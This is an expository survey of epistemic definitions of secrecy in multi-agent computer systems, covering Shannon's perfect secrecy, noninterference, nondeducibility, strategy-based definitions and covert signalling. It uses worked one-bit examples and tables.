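# Epistemic definitions of secrecy in multi-agent systems

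## Shannon secrecy and noninterference, 1949–1982

A multi-agent system consists of several agents (people, programs or devices) that act and exchange information while each sees only part of what happens. Under an epistemic definition of secrecy, which is stated in terms of knowledge, one agent keeps something secret from another, the observer, if the observer cannot come to know it from all of its observations. Computer scientists apply such definitions to ciphers, to operating systems that people with different security clearances share, and to services that promise their users anonymity.

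Designers of secure computer systems long relied on access control, a set of rules about which user may read or write which file, rather than on a definition of secrecy. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, objected that such rules describe a mechanism, so they give no guidance when the mechanism is inadequate, and that one can easily build systems that follow the rules as written but are plainly insecure. A program with legitimate access to a secret file can leak the secret by speeding up and slowing down in a pattern that another user can time, even though nobody has opened a file without permission.

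Later definitions of secrecy descend from two ideas about what a secrecy rule should prevent. Claude Shannon's idea, from cryptography, concerns what an observer learns. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer's, from the study of operating systems, concerns whose actions can affect what an observer sees. Halpern and O'Neill, in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, call the two traditions "quite different in flavor". The two ideas often lead to the same conclusion about a system. When the conclusions differ, one has to decide whether to forbid learning or influence.

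### Perfect secrecy

Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) published material from a confidential report he had written three years earlier. A sender and receiver agree on a key beforehand. The sender combines the key with a message to form a ciphertext, then sends it over a channel that others can tap, such as radio. To make the interceptor as strong as he could, Shannon assumed that the interceptor has unlimited time and labour and knows the whole method, including how likely the sender is to pick each key, but not which key was picked.

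Shannon represented an interceptor's beliefs about a message before seeing the ciphertext as a probability for each possible message, called the prior probability. After seeing the ciphertext, the interceptor can calculate a revised probability, the posterior probability. A system has perfect secrecy if the posterior equals the prior for every message and every ciphertext, whatever the priors were. The definition covers all priors because an interceptor who is already certain of the message will stay certain after seeing the ciphertext, so the posterior will equal the prior even if the cipher is weak.

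The smallest example has a one-bit message m, say 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no", and a one-bit key k that the sender picks by tossing a fair coin. The ciphertext is the exclusive-or of the two, written m ⊕ k, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The receiver recovers the message by applying the key again, since (m ⊕ k) ⊕ k = m. Suppose the interceptor thinks "yes" is three times as likely as "no". There are four possible pairs of message and key.

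| Message | Key | Ciphertext | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ("yes") | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 0 ("yes") | 1 | 1 | 3/8 |
| 1 ("no") | 0 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 1 ("no") | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |

If the interceptor hears a 0, only the top and bottom rows remain. Their total probability is 1/2, and the "yes" row contributes 3/8, so the posterior for "yes" is 3/4, the same as the prior. If the interceptor hears a 1, the two middle rows remain, and the posterior is again 3/4.

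Bayes' theorem explains why this works for any prior. With M for a message and E for a ciphertext,

P(M | E) = P(M) × P(E | M) / P(E).

The posterior on the left equals the prior P(M) exactly when P(E | M) = P(E), meaning that each ciphertext has the same probability whichever message the sender chose. Shannon proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for perfect secrecy, and cryptography notes from Boston University present it as a second definition. The equality of prior and posterior describes the interceptor's beliefs, whereas this equivalent condition describes the cipher.

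Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as messages. Under any one key, different messages must give different ciphertexts for the receiver to decode them, so there are at least as many ciphertexts as messages. Every message must be able to produce every one of these ciphertexts, or intercepting one would rule out some message. A message needs a different key for each ciphertext it produces, so there are at least as many keys as ciphertexts. The Vernam system, now better known as the one-time pad, meets the bound by repeating the one-bit scheme with a fresh random key bit for every message bit. Reusing a key bit for a second message bit breaks secrecy, because there are then four possible two-bit messages and only two keys. The exclusive-or of the two ciphertext bits equals the exclusive-or of the two message bits, so an interceptor learns whether the message bits are the same.

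Shannon also calculated how an interceptor's posterior probabilities change under a cipher without perfect secrecy, the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places and so has 26 keys. His text began with "creases". Intercepting one letter leaves the probabilities unchanged, so even this cipher is perfectly secret for a single letter. After four letters, two readings remain, CREA with probability 0.37 and PERN with 0.63, so the interceptor's best guess is wrong. After the fifth letter, only CREAS remains.

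### Knowledge as truth in every compatible world

Shannon identified the interceptor's knowledge with a set of propositions that have probabilities attached. He knew that these probabilities can be hard to obtain outside textbook cases, and remarked that a working cryptanalyst might be willing to sort messages only into "reasonable", "possible but unlikely" and "unreasonable". Logicians have a notion of knowledge that needs no probabilities. A possible world is one complete way that things might be, and an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world compatible with what the agent has observed. Halpern and O'Neill adopt this notion and add the runs, points and information sets needed to apply it to systems that change over time.

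Each row of the table above is such a world. An interceptor who hears a 0 is left with two of them, one where the message is "yes" and one where it is "no", and therefore knows neither the message nor the key. But the message bit and the key bit are equal in both worlds, so the interceptor knows that they are equal. An observer nearly always learns something from an observation, so a definition of secrecy has to specify which facts the observer must not learn. Shannon's footnote addresses a purist's objection that the enemy at least learns that a message was sent. His remedy was to include a blank among the messages and to encipher and send it when there is nothing to report.

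Shannon also insisted that the keys the sender might have used matter as much as the actual one, since without these alternatives there would be no secrecy. This is already the possible-worlds picture, but perfect secrecy requires more than ignorance in the logicians' sense. Suppose the sender's coin is biased and the key comes out 0 in 99 cases out of 100. After hearing a 0, the interceptor still has two compatible worlds and does not know the message. But if "yes" and "no" were equally likely before, "yes" now has a probability of 0.99, and most people would not call that a secret.

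### Noninterference

Shannon's interceptor only listens, whereas people who share a computer type commands, see responses and then type more. In this setting, security researchers call the users and data that need protection high, and the users who must learn nothing about them low. Information may flow only from low to high, so a high user may read what low users write.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, specified what such a system should achieve separately from how it works. They required noninterference, meaning that what the high users do has no effect on what the low users can see. Chong and Guo (2024), in *Language-Based Security*, trace the idea to Cohen, who said in 1976 that an output strongly depends on an input if two executions that differ only in that input give different outputs.

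Goguen and Meseguer modelled the computer as a state machine. At any moment the machine is in one state. One function, *do*, takes the current state, a user and a command, and gives the next state; another, *out*, takes a state and a user, and gives what that user sees. The machine always starts from the same state. A history is the list of commands so far, each with the user who issued it. To test for noninterference, take a history, delete every command from a high user, and run the machine again from the start on what is left. If w is the history and w* the shortened one, the requirement is

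out(w, low user) = out(w*, low user), for every history w,

where out(w, u) stands for what user u sees after the history w.

*Lecture 12, April 24* (2026), a set of slides from a UC Davis computer security course, describes a machine small enough to check by hand. Its state is a high bit, which starts at 0, and a low bit, which starts at 1. Heidi is the high user, and Lucy, the low user, can see only the low bit. Each command is a 0 or a 1, which the machine combines with the stored bits by exclusive-or. In the shared version, every command acts on both bits. In the separate version, Heidi's commands act on the high bit and Lucy's on the low bit.

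| Command | Shared version (high, low) | Separate version (high, low) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Heidi enters 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Lucy enters 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Heidi enters 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Deleting Heidi's commands leaves only Lucy's 1, which changes the low bit from 1 to 0 in either version. With Heidi's commands included, Lucy sees a 1 at the end in the shared version, so that version fails. In the separate version she sees a 0 with or without them. The requirement covers every history, so this one alone does not prove that the separate version passes. It does pass, because the low bit is always its starting value combined with Lucy's inputs, and Heidi's inputs never affect it. A version where Lucy's commands act on both bits and Heidi's act only on the high bit would pass for the same reason. Lucy would then affect what Heidi sees, which the policy allows.

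On these two machines, Lucy can learn about Heidi's actions exactly when those actions can influence what Lucy sees. Lucy knows the starting state and her own entry, so when the shared version leaves her with a 1, she can rule out every world where Heidi did nothing. On the separate version, what Lucy sees is compatible with anything Heidi might have done. Rushby describes the low user as an experimenter who enters a command and reads the output to learn about the history. The machine is secure if no such experiment can distinguish the real history from the shortened one.

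Because the test deletes high commands instead of only changing them, a machine that passes must hide even the fact that Heidi was active. If the separate version printed the low bit for Lucy after every command, including Heidi's, Lucy would see 1, 0, 0 where she should have seen a single 0. She could count the bits Heidi entered, though not learn their values, so the machine would fail the test. Shannon used blank messages to hide the same kind of activity.

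The definition has gaps, some of which Goguen and Meseguer pointed out themselves. They set aside breaches where someone infers forbidden information, by logic or statistics, from information he is allowed to have. Purdue University's course slides *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* list further assumptions, among them that the starting state holds nothing sensitive and that information enters only through commands. A machine that starts with a secret file inside it and prints the file for everyone passes the test, because there is no high command to delete. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* gives a more realistic case, a program that turns a low user's input into a high-level cryptographic key. If a channel is added that repeats every such key to low users, the system leaks the keys but still satisfies noninterference.

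### Machines that make choices

All of this assumes that the machine is deterministic, meaning that the same commands from the same starting state always produce the same outputs. *Do* and *out* are functions, so each has only one value for a given input. A nondeterministic machine can respond to the same commands in more than one way, perhaps because it draws random numbers or because its behaviour depends on events that nobody in the model controls, such as when one program interrupts another.

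The UC Davis course gives a similar example. Holly, a high user, edits a secret file. Lara, a low user, runs a program that prints the character at any position she asks for, or a random character if that position is empty. Lara may ask about the same empty position twice and get two different characters, although Holly has done nothing in between. The noninterference formula compares the output after the full history with the output after the shortened one, so it is undefined here, where neither history has a single output.

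There are three obvious ways to repair noninterference. The first is to require that Lara's outputs be identical in any two runs where she enters the same commands. This is too strict, because it would reject a machine that ignores the high user and shows Lara a coin toss, though nobody has interfered with her. The second is to compare the sets of outputs that are possible with and without the high commands, which is close to David Sutherland's 1986 definition, nondeducibility. This fails to catch the bent coin. Either ciphertext is possible whichever message the sender picks, so the sets are the same even though the interceptor is right 99 times in 100. The third is to compare the probabilities of the outputs, which would catch the bent coin and amounts to Shannon's condition that P(E | M) not vary with M. But it requires a probability for every choice the system makes. That is reasonable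 for a random-number generator, but there may be no defensible figure for interruptions or the habits of other users.

Nondeterminism also complicates histories, because a list of commands no longer determines what a machine can do next. McLean considers a machine that may respond to the input *a* with either *x* or *y*, and that can respond to a later input *b* with *c* only if its earlier response was *x*. Its possible behavior after *a* and *b* therefore depends on its response to *a*. Noce, in *Noninterference Security in Communicating Sequential Processes*, sets two conditions for any extension of noninterference to nondeterministic systems. It should rest on a mathematically precise theory of nondeterminism, and it should be at least as strong as the original on deterministic machines. These conditions are sensible but leave much open, and the literature contains many extensions that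 disagree with one another.

Noninterference handles even the one-bit cipher awkwardly. Suppose Heidi enters the message bit, a second high user enters the key bit, and the machine shows Lucy their exclusive-or. This machine is deterministic, so Goguen and Meseguer's definition applies, and the machine fails it because, with the key held fixed, Lucy's output changes whenever Heidi's bit does. Yet if the second user picks the key by tossing a fair coin, Lucy learns no more about the message than Shannon's interceptor did. The Purdue slides mention encrypting a message before sending it as a case where noninterference may be too restrictive. Moving the coin toss inside the machine does not help, because the machine is then nondeterministic and the 1982 definition does not cover it.

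## Nondeducibility, 1986–1990

David Sutherland's "A Model of Information" (*Proceedings of the 9th National Computer Security Conference*, 1986) proposed a definition of secrecy that also works for nondeterministic machines. Woizekowski and van der Meyden (*On Reductions from Multi-Domain Noninterference to the Two-Level Case*, 2016) credit him as the first to consider information flow in such systems. Goguen and Meseguer had compared what a low user sees with and without the high users' commands. Sutherland instead considered what the low user can rule out, an approach close to Shannon's but without the probabilities.

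### Sutherland's definition

Purdue University's lecture slides *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels* describe Sutherland's model as a state machine much like Goguen and Meseguer's, except that it may have several possible starting states. A possible world is one execution of the machine, meaning a starting state and the sequence of changes that follow. An information function assigns each world a value, such as everything Lucy has typed and seen, or a file's initial contents. Because the starting state is part of the world, his definition can protect a secret file that was in the machine from the beginning, which Goguen and Meseguer's test did not cover.

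Let W be the set of worlds, g the function that gives Lucy's view, and h the function that gives whatever she must not learn about. No information flows between g and h if

for all w and w′ in W, there is a w″ in W with g(w″) = g(w) and h(w″) = h(w′).

Nondeducibility requires that, for anything Lucy might see and any value the secret might have, at least one world contains both. So whatever Lucy sees, she cannot rule out any value of the secret.

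Two bits are enough to see how it works. Lucy sees one bit and Heidi has the other.

| World | Lucy's bit (g) | Heidi's bit (h) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 1 |

If all four worlds are possible, Lucy learns nothing about Heidi's bit. Seeing a 0 leaves worlds a and b, seeing a 1 leaves c and d, and Heidi's bit can be 0 or 1 in either pair. If the machine can never produce world c, Lucy still learns nothing from a 0, but a 1 leaves only world d, so she knows that Heidi's bit is 1. The formula also fails, because with w = d and w′ = a it requires a world where Lucy's bit is 1 and Heidi's is 0, which is the missing world c. One missing combination is enough to violate nondeducibility, even if Lucy would see a 0 in nearly every run.

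If the machine can produce neither a nor c, Heidi's bit is always 1 and Lucy knows it. The system still satisfies the definition, because Lucy learns nothing from her observation that she couldn't have worked out from the machine's design. Similarly, Shannon's interceptor learns nothing from the ciphertext if he is already certain of the message.

The one-bit cipher, which fails noninterference, satisfies nondeducibility if h is the message, because each combination of message and ciphertext occurs in one of the cipher's four worlds. But if h is the message and the key together, the cipher fails, because an interceptor who hears a 0 can rule out every pair in which the two bits differ. Whether a system is secure therefore depends on the choice of g and h.

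The choice of g matters just as much. In an example from Purdue University, x and y are secret whole numbers. If Lucy sees only x + y, or only x − y, any value of x is possible, because some value of y fits. But if she sees that the sum is 10 and the difference is 4, she can add them to get 2x = 14, so x is 7. Two displays that are harmless separately can reveal the secret together, so g has to include everything Lucy can see.

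On a deterministic machine with one high user, nondeducibility and noninterference are equivalent. In a proof sketch from Purdue University, g is everything Lucy types and sees, h is everything Heidi types, and either user may type anything or nothing. If nondeducibility holds, whatever Lucy sees is compatible with Heidi having typed nothing. A deterministic machine has only one response to Lucy's commands alone, so that response must be the one she saw, and deleting Heidi's commands does not change what Lucy sees. Conversely, if deleting Heidi's commands never changes what Lucy sees, Heidi could have typed anything, so Lucy can rule nothing out. The argument does not apply to the cipher, because the key is a second high input that h leaves out.

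### Two choices of the high view

Later authors often wrote their definitions in terms of traces. A trace lists what the low and high users each typed and saw at each step of a run. Halpern and O'Neill show that two of the best-known trace definitions are Sutherland's condition with particular choices of h. In both, g is everything the low user types and sees.

In Daryl McCullough's generalized noninterference (1987), h is the high user's inputs alone. For any two traces, there must be a third with the low user's inputs and outputs from the first and the high user's inputs from the second. The high outputs in the third trace can be anything. In McLean's separability, h is the high user's inputs and outputs, so the third trace must also have the high outputs from the second.

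A machine that shows Heidi each bit Lucy types, and shows Lucy nothing about Heidi, satisfies generalized noninterference because Heidi can type anything regardless of what Lucy does. It fails separability because no trace combines Lucy typing a 1 with Heidi seeing a 0. Separability therefore suits two users who should be isolated from each other, but it is too strict when a high user is allowed to read what low users write.

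Generalized noninterference is too weak in a different way. McLean's leaky key generator satisfies it, just as it satisfies the original definition, because there are no high inputs to protect. The sound version passes for the same reason. If the key depends only on the low user's input, the seed, and Lucy knows the program, she can in principle compute the key whether or not the machine repeats it. Taking h to be the key would therefore make both versions fail.

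McLean solved this by counting programs as inputs. Suppose the key generator runs one of two secret programs, one that copies a one-bit seed and one that flips it, and let h be the choice of program. If the machine keeps the key from Lucy, her seed is compatible with either program, so the system passes. If it repeats the key to her, she can compare it with her seed and tell which program ran, so the system fails. This classifies both versions correctly, though someone has to decide which programs count as high.

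McCullough himself gave up generalized noninterference for a stronger property, restrictiveness, because connecting two systems that satisfy generalized noninterference can produce a system that does not. This matters to engineers who build large systems from smaller ones. Halpern and O'Neill agree, but they would keep the meaning of secrecy separate from stronger properties that imply it.

### The symmetry objection

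Sutherland's condition stays the same if g and h trade places, so information flows from g to h exactly when it flows from h to g. McLean derived this with probabilities. Write H for a value of the high data and L for a value of the low data, each with a probability above zero. Nondeducibility requires that p(H | L) > 0 for all such values. Since

p(H | L) × p(L) = p(L | H) × p(H),

this holds exactly when p(L | H) > 0.

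Nondeducibility is symmetric, but a security policy for high and low users is not. Lucy may write a file that Heidi reads, and an auditor with high clearance may need a record of everything low users do. If Lucy writes a 1 and Heidi reads it, Heidi can rule out that Lucy wrote a 0. The policy allows Heidi to infer this. But Lucy can also rule out that Heidi read a 0, so if h is everything Heidi sees, Lucy has breached secrecy under nondeducibility by writing the file. McLean concluded that nondeducibility describes the sharing of information and not its flow.

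Halpern and O'Neill reply that the definition should protect only the part of Heidi's state that matters. In their narrower sense, an information function f picks out a part of one agent's state, and Heidi maintains f-secrecy if Lucy can never rule out any value of f. This is still Sutherland's condition, with h = f. But the reverse requirement, that Lucy maintain f-secrecy from Heidi, may not make sense, because f is a function of Heidi's state and need not be a function of Lucy's. They grant that g and h remain interchangeable in the formula but argue that this is harmless, because the symmetry disappears at the level of agents, "which is where it matters".

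To test this on the file, give Heidi a private bit in addition to the file.

| World | Lucy writes | Heidi reads | Heidi's private bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If h is the last two columns together, the system fails, because Lucy knows what Heidi reads. If f is the private bit alone, the system passes, because each value of that bit occurs with each thing Lucy might write. Heidi still learns what Lucy wrote. The symmetry now implies only that someone who knew just Heidi's private bit would learn nothing about what Lucy wrote, which nobody would object to. The reply works for this example, and the test still detects real leaks. If a fault shows Lucy the private bit, she can rule out its other value, and the system fails.

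It doesn't work for another of McLean's examples, in which Lucy, a low user, must type a number from some set, the machine shows the number to Heidi, a high user, and Heidi must then type a different number from the same set. If the set is 1, 2 and 3 and Lucy types 2, she knows that Heidi will not type 2. Even if f is Heidi's input alone, Lucy has ruled out one of its values, so the system fails. McLean considered the system intuitively secure because the information actually flows from Lucy to Heidi.

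Whether he was right depends on what secrecy is meant to prevent. Nothing Heidi does affects Lucy, so there is no breach if secrecy is meant to prevent influence. But Lucy has narrowed Heidi's number from three possibilities to two, which is a breach if secrecy is meant to prevent learning. Ruling out one value would matter if the number were a password, but much less if there were a million possible values.

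One can avoid the problem by considering only machines that accept any input at any time. Woizekowski and van der Meyden make this assumption, so that users cannot draw conclusions from a machine's refusal to accept an action. McLean allowed that there might be other reasons for such a restriction, but he objected to a concept of information flow that forces it on a model of security.

Choosing f can also be difficult under Halpern and O'Neill's reply. In the table, Heidi's own information is easy to separate from what came from Lucy. But if Heidi writes a report that draws on both, it is hard to decide whether the report belongs in f without considering where its contents came from. A judgement about influence can therefore enter a definition stated in terms of learning.

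### Likelihood, time and signalling

Nondeducibility misses the biased coin because it depends only on which combinations are possible, however improbable. An example from Purdue University uses a program like the one Lara used to read Holly's file, but at a filled position it returns the right letter 99.9% of the time and a random letter otherwise. Lara can never rule anything out, so the system is secure by Sutherland's definition, although almost every letter she reads from a filled position is correct. Halpern and O'Neill's example of a cosmic ray that occasionally garbles a message shows the same defect. Choosing different views cannot fix this, because the formula requires only that a suitable world exist.

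Meyers (2019), in *Secure Typed Languages*, describes a program that sets a public variable either to a secret number or to a random number up to 100. The program satisfies nondeducibility if the secret lies in the same range, because any number that appears could have been the random one. But someone who runs it many times will notice that one number comes up too often. A programmer may also implement this specification by always taking the first option, and the program then prints the secret every time. A specification can therefore satisfy nondeducibility while a faithful implementation of it does not.

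Meyers presents a remedy by Roscoe, which requires everything the observer sees to look deterministic. This condition rejects even a program that chooses between two public values without using any secret. Meyers defends the strictness by arguing that a secret could turn out to be correlated with the supposedly arbitrary choice, as happened with Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws in processors.

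Sutherland's definition, at least as he applied it to systems, also leaves out time. According to McLean, the views list the successive values of the inputs and outputs but not how long each value lasted. A program that leaks a secret by responding quickly or slowly therefore produces the same list either way. Including clock readings in g, which the general scheme allows, fixes this.

What a low user can deduce may depend on whether she has a clock. Halpern and O'Neill describe a system that can send Lucy, the low user, at most one signal, and only before Heidi, the high user, has typed anything. Without a clock, Lucy learns nothing about Heidi's current state from the signal, because Heidi may have typed any amount since. If Lucy can see that the signal arrived at noon, she knows that Heidi had typed nothing before noon.

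A view can also contain too much, as in separability, which compares whole traces that may be infinitely long. In another of Halpern and O'Neill's systems, Heidi types either 0s forever or 1s forever. Whichever she types, Lucy may see some number of 0s and then 1s forever. If Heidi types 0s, Lucy may instead see 0s forever. Lucy cannot tell at any moment what Heidi is typing, because a 1 may still appear even if Lucy has seen only 0s so far. But the system fails separability, because Lucy can see 0s forever only if Heidi types 0s. Halpern and O'Neill call this unreasonable, because agents make observations only at finite times.

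Finally, the definition does not account for a high user who wants to get a message out. If h is what Heidi types, a system that satisfies nondeducibility prevents Lucy from working out Heidi's keystrokes, but the keystrokes need not be the message. In a machine that Wittbold and Johnson described in 1990, Heidi sees each random bit before the machine combines it with her next input by exclusive-or, so she can choose an input that cancels the random bit and send Lucy any message she likes.

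## When users act to signal, 1990–2008

Todd Wittbold and Dale Johnson published their machine in *Information Flow in Nondeterministic Systems* (1990). The machine satisfies generalized noninterference, the version of nondeducibility that protects only what the high user types. Heidi, the high user who exploits it, could be a Trojan horse rather than a person. Security researchers worry about these malicious programs, which someone plants on the high side and which run with high clearance.

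### The exclusive-or machine

Halpern and O'Neill give a simplified version. Every input and output is one bit, and the machine works in steps that both users can count. At each step:

1. Heidi types a bit.
2. The machine shows Lucy the exclusive-or of Heidi's bit and the random bit that it showed Heidi one step earlier.
3. The machine picks a new random bit and shows it to Heidi.

At the first step there is no earlier random bit, so Lucy sees a 0. After that there are four cases.

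| Heidi types | Random bit Heidi saw one step earlier | Lucy sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whichever bit Lucy sees, Heidi may have typed a 0 or a 1. The same is true over many steps, because any sequence that Heidi might type is compatible, given the right random bits, with any sequence that Lucy might see after the opening 0. The machine therefore satisfies generalized noninterference.

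Suppose Heidi wants Lucy to see the bit x, and the last random bit Heidi saw was y. Heidi types x ⊕ y, and the machine shows Lucy y ⊕ (x ⊕ y), which equals x. Here is how Heidi sends 1011, starting at the second step.

| Step | Random bit Heidi saw one step earlier | Message bit | Heidi types | Lucy sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

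If the random bits had been 0, 1, 1, 0, Heidi would have typed 1101 instead of 0110, and Lucy would still have seen 1011. Each of the sixteen possible sequences of random bits leads Heidi to type a different sequence. So even if Lucy knows Heidi's method and reads the whole message correctly, she can't rule out any of the sixteen sequences Heidi might have typed. Generalized noninterference therefore keeps Heidi's keystrokes secret but doesn't prevent her from sending Lucy the message.

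The machine computes the same sum as the one-bit cipher, with the random bit as the key. The cipher's table multiplies the probability of the message by that of the key, which assumes that the two are independent. They aren't independent here, because Heidi chooses her keystroke based on the key.

Timing therefore matters, as Clark and Hunt's *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* (2008) shows with two short programs. Both repeatedly pick a random bit, read a bit from Heidi, and show Lucy the exclusive-or of the two. The "late" program shows Heidi the random bit after she types hers, and the "early" program shows it to her before. Heidi can signal to Lucy only with the early program. A definition based only on which inputs and outputs can occur together cannot distinguish the programs, because each round has the same four possible combinations of bits in both. Separability,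 which also protects what Heidi sees, rejects both programs, even though the late one is harmless, because Heidi's two bits together always determine what Lucy sees.

Clark and Hunt add that the machine appears in Shannon's 1958 paper on communication channels whose sender has side information. Shannon showed that such information can increase a channel's capacity. Here, if the random bits are fair, seeing them in time raises the capacity from zero to one bit per step.

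### Protecting the strategy

Wittbold and Johnson's remedy was to protect Heidi's strategy, the rule that fixes her next input from what she has seen and done so far. A system satisfies nondeducibility on strategies if every view that Lucy can have is compatible with every strategy that Heidi can follow. Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014), in *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, write this as an equation. Let V(π) be the set of views that Lucy might have when Heidi follows the strategy π. Then the requirement is

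V(π) = V(π′), for all strategies π and π′.

For a single step of the exclusive-or machine, Heidi has four strategies.

| Strategy | Types after seeing 0 | Types after seeing 1 | Lucy may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always type 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Always type 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Copy the random bit | 0 | 1 | 0 only |
| Type the opposite bit | 1 | 0 | 1 only |

The machine fails because the last two rows differ from the rest. If Lucy sees a 1, she knows that Heidi is not copying. The machine still satisfies generalized noninterference, because that definition covers only fixed sequences of keystrokes, which amounts to checking the top two rows. Cassez and colleagues call such strategies "blind" because they ignore everything Heidi sees. They use them to prove that nondeducibility on strategies is at least as strong as generalized noninterference. If every view is compatible with every strategy,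 it is compatible with the blind ones, and so with every sequence of keystrokes. Heidi gains nothing by tossing coins of her own, because a strategy that allows her more choices only adds to the views Lucy might have.

A definition that protects Heidi's message but not her strategy can miss a leak. Suppose Heidi may follow any strategy. When Lucy sees a 1, Heidi's message may be 1, or it may be 0 and Heidi may be sending the opposite of what she means. Lucy cannot rule out either message, so the message counts as secret, even though the two of them could have agreed beforehand on a convention that lets Lucy read it. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) makes this point about a sender who encrypts a secret. When the sender may use any strategy, the low agent cannot deduce the secret in general, but some strategies would reveal it to a low agent who knew the sender was using them. Nondeducibility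 on strategies avoids this problem because a message together with a convention for sending it is one strategy, and Lucy must not be able to rule out any strategy.

Halpern and O'Neill think that Wittbold and Johnson's machine reveals a fault in earlier models of the high user, Heidi, rather than in nondeducibility itself. Those models assumed that a record of inputs and outputs captures everything relevant about her. If Heidi plans to transmit a particular string, that plan is part of her local state, and the model should include it. Halpern and O'Neill therefore use an information function f that picks out her strategy. With a shared clock, nondeducibility on strategies is then f-secrecy, except that Lucy may know the time. This definition keeps Sutherland's formula and changes only h.

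This argument is persuasive about the formula, but it moves the difficulty to the model. The modeller has to remember to include the strategy and decide which strategies are possible. For example, the exclusive-or machine would be secure if Heidi could follow only blind strategies.

Taking the strategy as the secret also changes the verdict on McLean's example in which Heidi must type a different number from Lucy's, which nondeducibility rejects. A strategy for Heidi is a rule such as "type 2 after a 1, 3 after a 2 and 1 after a 3", and Lucy is free to type any number whichever permitted rule Heidi follows. Lucy can rule out no strategy, so the system passes, as McLean thought it should. (The proof that nondeducibility on strategies is the stronger property does not apply here, because it assumes that Heidi may type anything at any time. In McLean's system, every blind strategy would sometimes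 break the rules.)

The strategy includes what Heidi contributes but not what she passes on from Lucy. So although the definition is still about what Lucy can rule out, it gives the answer one would expect from a definition based on influence. However, it depends only on which views are possible, so like nondeducibility it misses a leak through a biased coin. Gray and Syverson later extended the definition to probabilities.

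Cassez and colleagues consider the older definition appropriate if Heidi can be trusted not to signal and is equally likely to behave in any of the ways open to her, but too weak if there may be a Trojan horse on her side. The stronger definition, nondeducibility on strategies, is harder to check. For a machine with finitely many states and a shared clock, they prove that checking the older definition takes memory polynomial in the size of the machine, whereas checking nondeducibility on strategies can require exponentially more. Their version of restrictiveness, McCullough's still stronger property, can be checked in polynomial time. Since restrictiveness implies nondeducibility on strategies, an engineer could check it first, but a machine that fails may still satisfy nondeducibility on strategies.

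### Signalling, probing and being tricked

In the exclusive-or machine, Heidi does all the signalling. Lucy only has to watch, and in the version Cassez and colleagues use, she has just one possible action. The observer can also be the active user. Lara was probing when she asked for one position after another in Holly's file, choosing her inputs to find out something Holly did not want to tell her.

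Moskowitz and Costich (1992), in *A Classical Automata Approach to Noninterference Type Problems*, describe probing in terms of states. Their machine's state is a list of variables, some high and some low, and Lucy sees only the low ones. Two states look the same to her if their low variables have the same values. For the machine to be secure, two states that look the same must still look the same after any sequence of low inputs. Suppose a machine stores Heidi's last bit in a high variable, and Lucy has a command that copies this variable into a low one. The states with a stored 0 and a stored 1 look the same only until Lucy enters the command. Moskowitz and Costich point out that a high user could also use a flaw like this to signal. Heidi could deliberately put the machine into one state or the other.

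Nondeducibility accounts for probing by Lucy as long as g includes what she types. The definition covers every view she can have, including those she gets by choosing her inputs cleverly, so a system fails the definition if any choice would let her rule out a value of the secret. The definition can't account for Heidi's clever choices in the same way, because h includes only the sequence of Heidi's inputs, not her reasons for choosing them.

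Strategies can matter even when the high user is not malicious, as an example that Clark and Hunt credit to David Sands shows. Alice and Bob use the same web site, and neither is supposed to learn anything about the other. Alice enters her credit card number, simplified here to a single bit c. The site picks a random bit k and shows Alice k ⊕ c, describing it as a special-offer code that she can enter later for a discount. When Alice enters some bit y, the site sends Bob k ⊕ y. If she enters the code as given, then y = k ⊕ c, and Bob receives k ⊕ k ⊕ c = c, her card number.

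Bob cannot see k, so the bit he receives rules out none of the four combinations of card number and code that Alice might have typed. The site could prove this to her. But a customer who wants a discount might sensibly adopt the strategy of typing back the code, and then a card number of 0 never causes Bob to receive a 1. Nondeducibility on strategies therefore rejects the site, even if Alice doesn't intend to signal anything to Bob.

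### Interactive programs

Web servers and programs with graphical interfaces take inputs and produce outputs as they run, but most definitions of secure information flow for programming languages assumed that a program receives all its inputs before it starts and produces its outputs when it ends. In 2006, O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong's *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs* applied Wittbold and Johnson's idea to programs that read and write as they run. Each user has a channel, and a strategy determines the user's next input from everything that has passed along that channel.

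The check fixes the initial values of a program's variables and Lucy's strategy, then replaces Heidi's strategy with any other. Every sequence of inputs and outputs that Lucy could have seen before the replacement must still be possible after it. Lucy's strategy has to stay the same because her own inputs are part of what she sees, and changing them would change her view even if Heidi's strategy stayed the same.

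This condition catches leaks that occur when a program fails to finish. One example program reads a number from Heidi, loops forever if the number is 0, and otherwise shows Lucy a 1. Lucy sees a 1 for every nonzero number Heidi types, but she never sees it if Heidi's strategy is to type 0, so the program fails the condition. The condition does not protect the initial values of variables, on the grounds that Heidi acts only through her channel. A program that prints an initial value to Lucy therefore passes, as it would under Goguen and Meseguer's test.

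O'Neill and colleagues guard against implementations that leak a secret through choices the specification left open. They imagine that all these choices have been made in advance and written in a list, and they require the program to be secure for every such list, even if Lucy can predict it. Clark and Hunt object that this condition cannot distinguish the late program from the early one. If the list sets the random bit to 0, Lucy sees exactly what Heidi types in both programs, so both fail. Clark and Hunt would separate choices that a specification leaves open from choices that a programmer includes as deliberate noise. O'Neill and colleagues can make this distinction by treating deliberate noise as a coin toss with a stated probability. A version of the program that uses a fair coin and never shows Heidi the result then satisfies their probabilistic condition.

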